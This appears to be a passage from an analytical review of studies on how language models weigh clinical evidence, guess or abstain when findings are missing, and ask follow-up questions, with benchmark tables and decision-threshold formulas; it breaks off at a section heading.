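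But updating too little would not by itself produce the pattern in the glaucoma table. If a model gave every finding half its proper weight, its estimate for a patient with an abnormal rim and abnormal atrophy would be 63% instead of 96%. It would answer "sick" at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%, so its yes/no answers would look like those of a model that weighs findings correctly but uses a higher threshold. It would still rank all patients in the right order, because it shrinks all the evidence by the same proportion. Discrimination falls only if the model shrinks some findings more than others, or treats the same finding differently from one patient to the next.

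Models also sometimes update too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models a sequence of 100 coin flips and asked after each one how likely the next was to be heads. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. In an older comparison with 553 clinicians, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, a language model's median estimate for pneumonia fell from 72% to 25% after a negative test, which divides the odds by almost 8. The reference ranges, 25–42% before the test and 10–19% after it, correspond to dividing the odds by about 3. The model gave the negative result too much weight, which fits the view that models combine findings badly, but it also gave a positive result too much weight.

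A model can also respond more strongly to evidence that a patient is worse than to evidence that the patient is better. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, altered the breathing measurements of intensive-care patients and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate their risk of needing a ventilator. Much worse measurements raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. The difference remained after they adjusted for how far each estimate could still rise or fall, but it reversed when the measurements changed only slightly. A model that responded this way when diagnosing glaucoma would give abnormal findings more weight than normal ones, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues described.

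Models can also stick to a first impression. When Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points. In 272 of 330 cases in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a model that had a wrong diagnosis before receiving a new fact still had a wrong one afterwards. Not every new fact justified a change, so this figure doesn't measure how often models failed to revise a diagnosis when they should have.

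Another test by Samanta and colleagues is the closest parallel to the argument about the weights. The models were given a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer this was, and predicted the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Asking the models to base the prediction explicitly on the inferred type could help, but the predictions were still less accurate than the inferred type should have allowed. A language model that can state sensible weights for four eye findings may likewise fail to use them when it makes the diagnosis itself.

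## Whether missing information makes models withhold or guess

Researchers mostly report that language models tend to commit to an answer when a case is missing a key fact, even if "I don't know" is one of the choices. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite in the glaucoma study. If models usually commit, GPT-4o's missed glaucoma cases need a narrower explanation than a general reluctance to do so.

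Some incomplete cases still have a definite answer, so a model can be wrong to withhold as well as wrong to guess. A test that counted only guesses would give a perfect score to a model that abstained on every incomplete case. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on incomplete cases with and without a definite answer. The models made both mistakes, but they guessed far more often than they withheld.

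### Exam questions without the key fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half came from US medical licensing exams and half from a private set of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewrote the question without it. Each question then had four versions: complete or incomplete, and with or without an option to abstain.

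The table shows how often six of the models abstained on the licensing questions when they had to answer directly, without worked examples.

| Model | Abstained on complete questions (%) | Abstained with the key fact removed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 4 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 3 |
| MedGemma-4B | 1 | 1 |

Removing the key fact raised the abstention rate by at most 11 percentage points for any model in this setting. The differences between models were much larger. Qwen2.5-7B withheld answers to 38% of the questions that contained everything it needed, while Phi-4 answered 97% of the questions that lacked the key fact.

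The published abstention rates for GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models are doubtful. They are exactly zero in every setting, which would mean that GPT-4o guesses more readily than any model in the table. The same zeros appear for the versions that had no abstention option, where the other models have no value, so they may be placeholders. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's printed results for the complete and incomplete versions also match to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

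Whether a model should have abstained depends on how much the missing fact mattered. Human reviewers thought a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 incomplete questions given to Qwen models. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11. Five of their seven abstentions were therefore right, a precision of 71%, but abstaining at random would have been right 78% of the time, because 38 of the 49 questions warranted it. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but this small sample provides no evidence that the models could tell when to abstain.

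The models did react to the missing fact in other ways. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the licensing questions fell from 82% to 69%. Its *prediction set*, a group of options built to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, grew from an average of 1.9 options to 2.7. So the model's probabilities partly reflected the loss of information, even if its final choices did not.

Machcha and colleagues report that adding an abstention option increased uncertainty more than removing a fact did. Part of that increase came from simply having one more option to count. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step on the clinical questions, its prediction set already contained every option, so adding another increased the set's size from 5.71 to 6.71.

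Qwen3-8B's abstention rates on complete and incomplete licensing questions differed more when it was given worked examples. With them, it abstained on 6% of complete questions and 29% of incomplete ones, compared with 8% and 13% without them. But the model could have copied this difference from the examples without noticing that a fact was missing. Abstaining was the right answer in about a quarter of the examples given for incomplete questions and in none of those given for complete questions.

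The instructions also encouraged guessing. They stated that exactly one option was correct and asked the models to make their "best effort" to select it. Taken literally, this wording gave little reason to treat "abstain" as a correct answer.

### Exam questions without a right answer

The wording of an abstention option can change how often models choose it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept all the patient information but replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions and on difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*.

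When the three answers left in the *JAMA* cases were all wrong, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" in about 30% of cases, slightly more than the 25% expected from picking at random. Several open models chose it less than 25% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models picked a wrong answer.

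Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate a "humility deficit". They argue that models avoid abstaining, and avoid it more when the option to abstain sounds less authoritative. Models may also be taking the options literally. If a model identifies the disease and sees that the usual treatment isn't listed, "None of the Above" is true and "I don't know" is false. Also, the question in the *JAMA* cases is "What would you do next?", and the second-best action may be better than none.

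The literal reading explains less of the results when Guo and colleagues offered both options. They told the models to pick "None of the Above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were unsure. GPT-5.2 picked "I don't know" in under 1% of cases and GPT-4o in under 3%, although both were often wrong. On the *JAMA* cases, the 17 models together chose a wrong answer 71% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time. Adding the "I don't know" option made some models, including GPT-5.2, choose slightly more wrong answers on these cases.

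Guo and colleagues think training on human ratings teaches models to comply with a request even when the evidence is incomplete. This is the opposite of the idea that such training makes models too cautious. Their experiment can't show which is right, because they tested only models that had already been through chatbot training.

### When a missing finding cannot change the answer

Removing a fact makes a case harder, but it doesn't always leave the answer open. With a medical scoring rule, for example, anyone can work out every total that the missing items allow to see whether the answer depends on them.

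The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

Take a 65-year-old man who has had a stroke, with no record of whether he has heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes. The stroke gives him 2 points and his age gives him none. If he has none of the three conditions his total is 2, and if he has all of them it is 5. He is at high risk either way, so this is a *determinable case*: the answer would be the same whatever the missing findings turned out to be. (Watanabe and colleagues print the range as 3 to 5, but their own points give 2 to 5.)

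If his stroke history is also unrecorded, his total could be anything from 0 to 5, and the right answer is "unable to determine". A case can also be determined to be not high risk. If the man has had no stroke and does not have heart failure or diabetes, his total is at most 1 even if he has high blood pressure.

In general, let *S*min and *S*max be the lowest and highest possible totals and *T* the threshold. A case is determinable if

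*S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*,

and undeterminable if

*S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max.

ClinDet-Bench applies this test to 16 scores, including CURB-65. A physician with ten years of clinical experience wrote 188 short cases: 64 with every item present, 60 with items missing but enough information to determine the answer, and 64 with too little information to determine it. The model is told which score to use and answers "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Watanabe and colleagues first asked each model to explain the scores and counted its results only for the scores it explained correctly, so its mistakes should not be due to ignorance of the rules.

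### Both mistakes on one test

The eight models were right 95% to 100% of the time when every item was present. The table gives their accuracy on incomplete cases with three kinds of prompt. The first asks only for the answer. The second, the cautious prompt, asks for step-by-step reasoning, warns that any mistake would have terrible consequences, and tells the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. The third gives worked examples and instructions for computing the lowest and highest totals.

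| Model | Determinable: answer only (%) | Determinable: cautious (%) | Determinable: worked examples (%) | Undeterminable: answer only (%) | Undeterminable: cautious (%) | Undeterminable: worked examples (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 83 | 94 | 9 | 30 | 96 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 93 | 39 | 41 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 77 | 93 | 58 | 58 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 98 | 90 | 53 | 60 | 97 |
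| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 60 | 68 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 74 | 93 | 64 | 75 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91 | 93 | 89 | 41 | 45 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 74 | 98 | 52 | 65 | 90 |

Premature judgement was more common than unnecessary abstention. When a fourth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without the warnings, the models gave a definite answer to 216 of 452 undeterminable cases (48%). They were wrong on 53 of 428 determinable cases (12%), and some of those errors were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

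GPT-4o, the decider in the glaucoma study, had the lowest accuracy of the eight models on determinable cases when asked only for an answer, getting 16 of 56 wrong. It also guessed on 25 of 60 undeterminable cases. It therefore showed some of the hesitation that Wang and colleagues described but was not cautious overall.

Gemini 3 Pro almost never withheld an answer that the findings supported. In the first version of the paper, which Watanabe and colleagues released in February 2026 with half as many cases, the model got every determinable case right with all three prompts. In the July version, it missed one or two of 58. But it also guessed on nearly half of the undeterminable cases, so its success on determinable ones may come partly from a general tendency to answer.

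GPT-5.2 is the extreme example. When asked only for an answer, it chose "Unable to determine" in 5 of 56 undeterminable cases and at most 5 of 52 determinable ones, so whether a case was determinable had almost no effect on whether the model abstained.

Watanabe and colleagues describe a trade-off in which fewer guesses "inevitably" mean more unnecessary abstention, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. Across the eight models and three prompts, the correlation between accuracy on determinable and undeterminable cases was −0.45 in the first version (*p* = 0.027). With twice as many cases, it was −0.35 (*p* = 0.097), which could be due to chance.

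The individual results don't show an inevitable trade-off either. The cautious prompt raised the models' average accuracy on undeterminable cases to 55%, from 47% with the answer-only prompt, and lowered it on determinable cases by only about one point. Llama 4 Maverick did show a trade-off, gaining 11 points on undeterminable cases and losing 9 on determinable ones. But GPT-4o withheld no more often on undeterminable cases with the cautious prompt, and it did slightly better on determinable ones.

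Worked examples raised the average to about 93% on determinable cases and 94% on undeterminable ones. Most models improved on both, though Gemini 3 Pro fell from 98% to 90% on determinable cases. The models can evidently do the arithmetic, and their main failing is not doing it unprompted. Watanabe and colleagues are right that this doesn't help a patient who doesn't know which facts matter, but designers of diagnostic systems could easily put such instructions in a prompt.

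### Filling gaps and stopping at them

A physician read the models' reasoning for 245 of the mistakes they made with the step-by-step prompt and sorted the mistakes by type. In 186 of them (76%), the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items and treated the result as settled. In another 41 (17%), it had treated the fact that information was missing as decisive. In the first version of the paper, these shares were 82% and 14%. The shares are approximate, because the accuracy tables in the July version imply 275 mistakes with this prompt, not 245.

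Gemini 3 Pro made the first kind of mistake on a man with acute pancreatitis. The Glasgow-Imrie score gives a point for each of eight abnormal findings, and 3 points mean severe disease. Four findings were normal and four were missing, so the total could range from 0 to 4. The model identified that at least three of the missing findings would have to be abnormal to reach 3 points, rated this as unlikely, and answered "Not met".

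That isn't a foolish bet. If each missing test had an independent 20% chance of being abnormal, at least three would be abnormal in under 3% of such patients. At 40% each, the figure would be 18%, and it would be higher if the same illness tended to affect several tests together. The question in ClinDet-Bench is whether the findings logically settle the score, but a model may give whichever answer is more probable. Some of the guesses the benchmark counts as wrong would probably turn out right once the tests came back, but a doctor would be unlikely to want to rely on a guess when a blood test could settle the question.

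In the clearest example of the second kind of mistake, GPT-5.2 withheld an answer about a newborn that the findings had already settled. The Apgar score rates five signs from 0 to 2 each, and in this test a total of 7 or more counts as normal. The four recorded signs already added up to 7, and the missing one, muscle tone, could only add points. GPT-5.2 worked out the points for each recorded sign but answered "Unable to determine" because one sign was missing.

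The physician also put mistakes in the second group if the model had chosen the more serious verdict as a precaution instead of abstaining, so 17% overstates how often the models withheld a diagnosis for this reason.

The structure of the score mattered too. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on undeterminable cases was 59% for scores with up to five items and 32% for longer ones. Unnecessary caution depended more on how far a total could vary without crossing the threshold than on the number of items. Accuracy on determinable cases was 91% for scores with little room on at least one side of the threshold and 80% for those with more room on both.

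Asking the models to check their own work did not help. In the first version, when asked only for the verdict, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to undeterminable cases, although only 11 were right. A model that has filled a gap with a plausible value apparently rates that value as plausible again when it checks the answer.

Watanabe and colleagues did not test doctors, since the task has a fixed procedure and a careful person could in principle score 100%. Busy doctors might score lower. A written case often leaves out symptoms the patient doesn't have, so a reader may reasonably assume that a patient doesn't have diabetes if the case doesn't mention it. Some of the models' guesses could come from this kind of assumption. It can't explain the pancreatitis case, where Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing blood tests.

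### Complete evidence and divided opinions

Models sometimes withhold a diagnosis even when the evidence is complete, and conflicting findings can make them do so more often. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models all the findings from 1,035 cases over several turns, then asked for a diagnosis without providing a list of options. The prompt allowed the models to abstain if the information was insufficient, but not merely because a case was difficult.

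The abstention rate ranged from 0.2% for Med42-70B to 11.9% for MedGemma-27B, and GPT-5-mini's was 5.3%. In a smaller trial of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never abstained. Because the original exam questions gave enough information to answer, these rates roughly measure unnecessary withholding.

Some of that withholding was useful. Allowing MedGemma-27B to abstain cut its wrong diagnoses from 35.3% of cases to 26.7%, while its correct ones fell from 64.7% to 61.4%. GPT-5-mini gained less, as its wrong diagnoses fell by 2.3 percentage points and its correct ones by 3.0. These comparisons use separate runs, so small differences may be noise.

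Fang and colleagues then told the models what five clinicians thought, without adding any findings. Some supported the correct diagnosis, and the rest supported the same wrong one.

| Model | Abstained with no opinions (%) | Three of five clinicians wrong (%) | One of five clinicians wrong (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.3 | 15.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
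| MedGemma-27B | 11.9 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 7.1 | 23.5 | 7.1 |
| Med42-70B | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Med42-8B | 4.0 | 26.3 | 8.0 |

When the clinicians split three to two in favour of the wrong diagnosis, six of the seven models abstained more often than when given no opinions. A single dissenter had a much weaker effect. When four clinicians supported the correct diagnosis and one opposed it, GPT-5-mini abstained less often than it did without their opinions.

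Wang and colleagues claim that one normal finding among several abnormal ones makes a model hesitate. In ROUNDS, one doctor's opinion against four others usually didn't make models hesitate, but a nearly even split did. This shows that disagreement between doctors can make models withhold a diagnosis, but it doesn't test what happens when findings conflict, because a doctor's vote for another disease is different from a normal result that counts against the suspected one.

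Pressure towards a single diagnosis mostly led the models to answer wrongly rather than abstain. When Fang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that several experienced clinicians favoured the wrong diagnosis, it replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and abandoned 43 others by abstaining. MedGemma-27B replaced 320 and abandoned 77.

### Why the glaucoma result looks different

The results for GPT-4o vary so much between studies that the model alone can't explain them.

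| Study | What was missing | Possible answers | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The cup-to-disc ratio, in one condition | Free text, reduced to "yes" or "no" | About 5 of 40 sick patients found |
| Machcha and colleagues | The key fact in an exam question | One of several options, or "abstain" | Abstention rate printed as 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | The correct option | A wrong option, or one of three forms of abstention | "None of the Above" in about 30% of *JAMA* cases |
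| Watanabe and colleagues | Items in a medical score | "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine" | 58–65% right on undeterminable cases and 71–77% on determinable ones, without worked examples |

The studies also used different releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 (Machcha and colleagues) and November 2024 (Watanabe and colleagues). Several other differences between the studies could matter more, but there is evidence that only some of them have an effect.

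The way researchers record answers could explain much of the apparent contradiction, though this is conjecture. If GPT-4o assumed that the missing cup-to-disc ratio was normal, as models often did with missing items in ClinDet-Bench, it would be more likely to answer that the patient did not have glaucoma. That would be a premature judgement, but the study's yes/no scoring could not distinguish it from withholding a diagnosis.

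Even if GPT-4o assumed that the missing ratio was normal, that alone would not explain the missed cases. By the likelihood ratios calculated earlier, a patient with an abnormal rim and abnormal atrophy has a 96% probability of glaucoma if the ratio is unknown and about 90% if it is normal. GPT-4o would also have had to give the ratio far too much weight, which is plausible for a finding that Wang and colleagues call the gold standard. The assumption also does not explain why GPT-4o flagged 25 healthy people, since a normal ratio should have made it less likely to flag them.

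A model that commits to an answer in MedAbstain, CLEAR or ROUNDS has to choose a particular disease, treatment or other option. In the glaucoma study, a model could instead answer "no", meaning that the disease was absent, so a readiness to guess could show up as many "no" answers.

ClinDet-Bench supports this indirectly. Watanabe and colleagues report that the models' main mistakes came from treating unmentioned findings as absent, which lowers most total scores and so favours "Not met". But none of these studies gave a model the same patients twice, once with a yes/no question and once with a list of diseases, so the effect of the default is untested.

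The way a prompt presents abstention affects how often models abstain. In CLEAR, GPT-5.2 abstained twice as often when the option was "None of the Above" instead of "I don't know", and the cautious prompt in ClinDet-Bench made several models guess less. The glaucoma study's prompt is unpublished, so readers can't tell whether its wording had a similar effect.

Guo and colleagues removed the correct option, which tests whether a model will reject a list with no correct answer. Fang and colleagues cite another such test, whose title gives its result, *LLMs (almost) never abstain under medical uncertainty* (Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026). These tests reveal little about how a decider would respond to a missing eye measurement, which reduces the evidence about the patient but doesn't change the possible answers.

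MedAbstain is a closer comparison, but its exam questions contain many clues. Answering the licensing questions directly, without an option to abstain, GPT-4o got 68% of the complete ones right and 62% of those missing the key fact, so the fact can't have been indispensable in most of them. The glaucoma decider had only two findings left without the cup-to-disc ratio. A reasonable guess is that models are more likely to give a diagnosis when the missing fact is part of a long, familiar kind of story than when it is part of a short list of measurements, but none of these studies compared the two formats with the same patients.

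ClinDet-Bench tested all eight models on the same kind of case, which allows a direct comparison of older and newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3-pro, all newer than GPT-4o, withheld far less than it did on determinable cases. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 are also newer, but they did about as badly as GPT-4o on those cases when given the cautious prompt. GPT-5.2 withheld less than GPT-4o on determinable cases but guessed much more on undeterminable ones.

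The order was different in CLEAR, where GPT-5.2 rejected bad lists more often than GPT-4o did. Newer models therefore seem less likely to withhold an answer that the evidence supports, but not consistently better at recognising when it supports none. The newest model in ClinDet-Bench dates from December 2025. With worked examples, even GPT-4o reached 93% on determinable cases and 90% on undeterminable ones, so later models may well check the possible totals without being told to, which would reduce both mistakes.

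## When withholding a diagnosis is the right decision

Watanabe and colleagues could mark each withheld answer right or wrong because a medical score has a fixed threshold. Most diagnoses have no such score. The findings give only a probability of disease, and a doctor who isn't sure enough can order another test or refer the patient to a specialist. A model that withholds a diagnosis may be doing the same.

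### One photograph and the glaucoma guidelines

GPT-4o's reply that it was difficult to diagnose glaucoma from one photograph agrees with current guidelines. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, tells clinicians to offer five tests when diagnosing chronic open-angle glaucoma, the most common form: a visual field test, an eye pressure measurement, a slit-lamp examination of the optic nerve (using a microscope that gives a view in depth), an inspection of the eye's drainage angle and a measurement of corneal thickness. The list dates from 2017, and NICE last reviewed the guideline in March 2025. NICE also asks for an image of the optic nerve, such as a photograph or a scan of the nerve layers, but only as a baseline for later comparison.

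The European Glaucoma Society's September 2025 guidelines call for much the same tests at a first visit. *Advancing evidence-based glaucoma care* (Kozimor, Gajdzis and Kaczmarek, 2026) reports that the guidelines also advise against diagnosing glaucoma from a nerve-layer scan alone. *WGA consensus glaucoma definition* (O’hEineachain, 2016) describes an earlier, less strict World Glaucoma Association report that accepted changes on such a scan as enough for a diagnosis, even with a normal visual field. But one of the experts behind that report named *progressive* thinning of the nerve layer as one of the best signs, and seeing progression takes at least two images.

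Clinics also have a category for people they cannot yet diagnose, which NICE calls "suspected" glaucoma. If the clinician can't tell whether the disease has developed, perhaps because the patient couldn't manage the tests, NICE sets the next visit in 6 to 12 months if the eye pressure is under control and in 1 to 4 months if it isn't. Most people in this category with a pressure below 24 mmHg should get no treatment. One reason for this restraint is overdiagnosis. The European Glaucoma Society's *The Science behind the Tip* cites a study in Thessaloniki that found considerable overdiagnosis among older people, and warns that unnecessary treatment can cause problems.

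This defence applies to the LLM decider as well as to GPT-4o alone, because all four indicators came from the same photograph. A decider that followed the guideline would have asked for further tests on every patient, so its recall under yes/no scoring would have been zero. However, GPT-4o did not do this, since it called 25 healthy people sick based on the rim and atrophy findings.

The guidelines also don't support answering "no". NICE tells clinicians to refer a patient whose optic nerve looks damaged at the slit lamp, even if the eye pressure and visual field are normal. A good answer about a suspicious eye therefore includes a referral for the missing tests as well as the statement "I can't diagnose this from a photograph".

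### When to treat, test or wait

Pauker and Kassirer developed the standard theory of this choice in 1975 and 1980. The 1975 version has only two options, to treat or not to treat. As set out in *The threshold model revisited*, it leads to the same formula as the decision threshold described earlier. If *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease *p* meets the condition

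*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The 1980 version adds a test. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains, the doctor does nothing below a lower threshold, treats without testing above an upper one, and tests in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how both follow from the test's accuracy. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. A positive result must be able to lift the patient over the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, and a negative result must be able to bring the patient back below it. If the test itself is free and harmless, the thresholds, expressed as odds, are

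lower threshold = (*H* / *B*) / *LR*₊

upper threshold = (*H* / *B*) / *LR*₋

where *LR*₊ and *LR*₋ are the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result. An expensive or risky test narrows the range between them.

Suppose, for illustration, that needless treatment is as bad as missed treatment, and that a visual field test detects 80% of glaucoma cases and clears 90% of healthy people. The likelihood ratios are 8 and 0.22, so the thresholds are 11% and 82%. The patient from the earlier example, with a 59% probability of glaucoma, falls between them. An abnormal visual field would raise the probability to 92% and a normal one would lower it to 24%, so the doctor should test before deciding on treatment.

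*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends decision thresholds to other actions, including referral to a higher level of care. A needless referral does less harm than needless treatment, so the threshold for referral is lower. If failing to refer a sick patient is nine times as bad as referring a healthy one, a clinic should refer anyone with more than a 10% chance of being sick, including the patient at 59%.

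Suppose 100 patients like this one appear in a yes/no benchmark, and 59 of them have glaucoma. One decider replies each time that glaucoma is likely but that the patient needs a visual field test first. If the researchers record this reply as "no", they count all 59 cases as missed. Another decider answers "yes" each time, so it finds all 59 cases and raises 41 false alarms. In a clinic, both would send all 100 patients for the same test.

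The benchmark has a point, since a decider that must choose and considers both mistakes equally bad should answer "sick" at 59%.

### Putting a price on withholding

Chow's rule, from 1970, applies to any classifier that is allowed to withhold an answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the penalties behind the rule as 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and *c* for withholding. The expected penalty for giving the most probable answer is 1 minus its probability, so a classifier should withhold when that probability is below 1 − *c*.

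With two possible answers, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, the rule becomes:

- "sick" if *p* is above 1 − *c*,
- "healthy" if *p* is below *c*,
- "cannot tell" otherwise.

If the penalty for withholding is a fifth of the penalty for an error (*c* = 0.2), the decider withholds when the probability of sickness is between 20% and 80%, which includes the patient at 59%. It would answer "sick" for this patient only if *c* were above 0.41. If *c* were 0.5 or more, it would never withhold, because even a coin toss would have no greater expected penalty.

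Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm and *c* is still 0.2. The decider should then answer "healthy" only when the probability of disease is below about 2%, but the threshold for "sick" stays at 80%. If a decider can withhold, giving more weight to missed cases should make it slower to reassure people, but gives it no reason to diagnose more of them.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. An estimate can still be good enough, because the decider only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. With *c* at 0.2, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Choosing *c* is a larger difficulty, because the cost of withholding depends on what happens to the patient afterwards.

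### Asking and deferring

A model that withholds a diagnosis can ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician, and these have different drawbacks. The patient with a 59% probability of glaucoma has not been checked for atrophy. By the likelihood ratios calculated earlier, there is a 37% chance that a check would find it, which would raise the probability of glaucoma above 99%. Otherwise the probability would fall to 35%, and the diagnosis would still be uncertain. It makes sense for the model to ask about atrophy first and hand the case to a clinician only if the answer doesn't settle the diagnosis. When the available findings already determine the diagnosis, asking for more wastes time.

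In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) took 50 patients with 49 different diseases from a synthetic dataset and showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's findings, which gave 200 test cases. In each case, the model could choose a diagnosis from a list, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not include the percentage shown. If the model asked, it saw the unanswered questions, picked one and received the answer from the patient's record. It then had to diagnose or defer.

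| Model | Diagnosed at once (%) | Asked (%) | Deferred at once (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5 | 65.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. A scale with only "diagnose" and "abstain" would show that GPT withheld a diagnosis more often than Gemini (46.5% of cases against 35%), but not that Gemini nearly always did so by asking and GPT more often by deferring. The dataset gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action, so the results can't show which model chose best. GPT also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have affected its choices.

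When every finding was visible, Qwen still asked for more information in 25 of 50 cases, compared with 3 for Gemini and 1 for GPT. There was some reason to ask, since nothing in its input showed that no findings were left, and a real patient can always answer another question. But Qwen did not need more information in most of these cases. When Yang and Wu gave it the same 50 cases with only the options to diagnose or abstain, it diagnosed 44 and was right in 35.

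They ran this comparison for Qwen on all 200 cases:

| Final result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen no longer gave a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases it had previously got right. It avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, by deferring or by finding the right answer. Its total number of wrong diagnoses barely changed, because it made at least 12 new ones in cases where it had previously been right or had abstained.

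In the published counts, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2 when every finding was visible, probably in large part because half of these cases ended with a question that had no answer. When findings were still hidden and a question could reveal more, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. Qwen was right in 32 of the 37 cases it diagnosed immediately, but in only 46 of the 71 it diagnosed after asking. The cases it asked about were presumably harder, but Qwen could have deferred them.

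Qwen's questions were no better than random ones. Yang and Wu repeated each case with a randomly chosen question in place of Qwen's. In the 81 cases where the two questions differed, Qwen's led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

### Better questions

Earlier researchers had similar trouble getting models to ask useful questions. In MediQ (2024), Li and colleagues let models question a patient whose initial description was incomplete. According to Yang and Wu, simply prompting the models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse.

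A model also has to judge when to stop asking. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for deciding this on 3,061 cases from three datasets, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. Without an explicit method, GPT-4 took 8 to 9 turns per case and was right in 51% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset. A method from MediQ, in which the model rates its confidence on a scale with a description for each level, raised accuracy to between 63% and 65% and cut the turns to about 5.

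KnowGuard itself relies less on the model's confidence. It searches a network of medical facts, drawn from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines, for facts relevant to the patient. It gives the model the most relevant ones before the model decides whether to ask another question. This raised accuracy to between 66% and 71%, again with about 5 turns.

Dang and colleagues report that KnowGuard gained 3.9 percentage points in accuracy with 7.3 fewer turns, but the comparison is with a slow method that needed 12 to 14 turns. In the same round of tests, where every method also wrote out its reasons and combined several answers, KnowGuard beat the MediQ scale by almost 9 points but saved no turns. Part of KnowGuard's gain may come from asking more questions, since its step for ranking the facts added 3 to 6 points of accuracy but roughly doubled the number of turns.

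Choosing the right question is a separate problem, and Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, treat it mathematically. Their system lists candidate diagnoses with probabilities *pᵢ* and measures the uncertainty among them by their entropy:

*E* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible question, the system estimates how much the answer would reduce entropy on average, then asks the one with the largest reduction. For the glaucoma patient at 59%, checking for atrophy would reduce entropy from 0.98 to an average of 0.61. MedClarify also adjusts the measure for related diseases, so doubt between two kinds of pneumonia counts for less than doubt between pneumonia and a heart attack.

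Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify with Llama 3.3 70B on 469 cases. When the model could not ask questions, hiding the laboratory results lowered its accuracy by 19.8 points, and hiding the imaging results lowered it by 16.6. When they hid every category of finding at once, MedClarify was 26.9 points more accurate than the model without questions, but only 5.7 points more accurate than the same model asking ordinary questions. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from being able to ask questions at all.

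The model here started with very little information and asked nine or ten questions per case on average, whereas Qwen could ask only one. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction with the MediQ and Qwen results.

The choice of question mattered much more when only one category was missing, which is closer to the case with the missing cup-to-disc ratio. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the imaging results hidden, ordinary questions raised accuracy by about 1 point, while MedClarify's questions raised it by 23.7 points.

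### Knowing which cases to hand over

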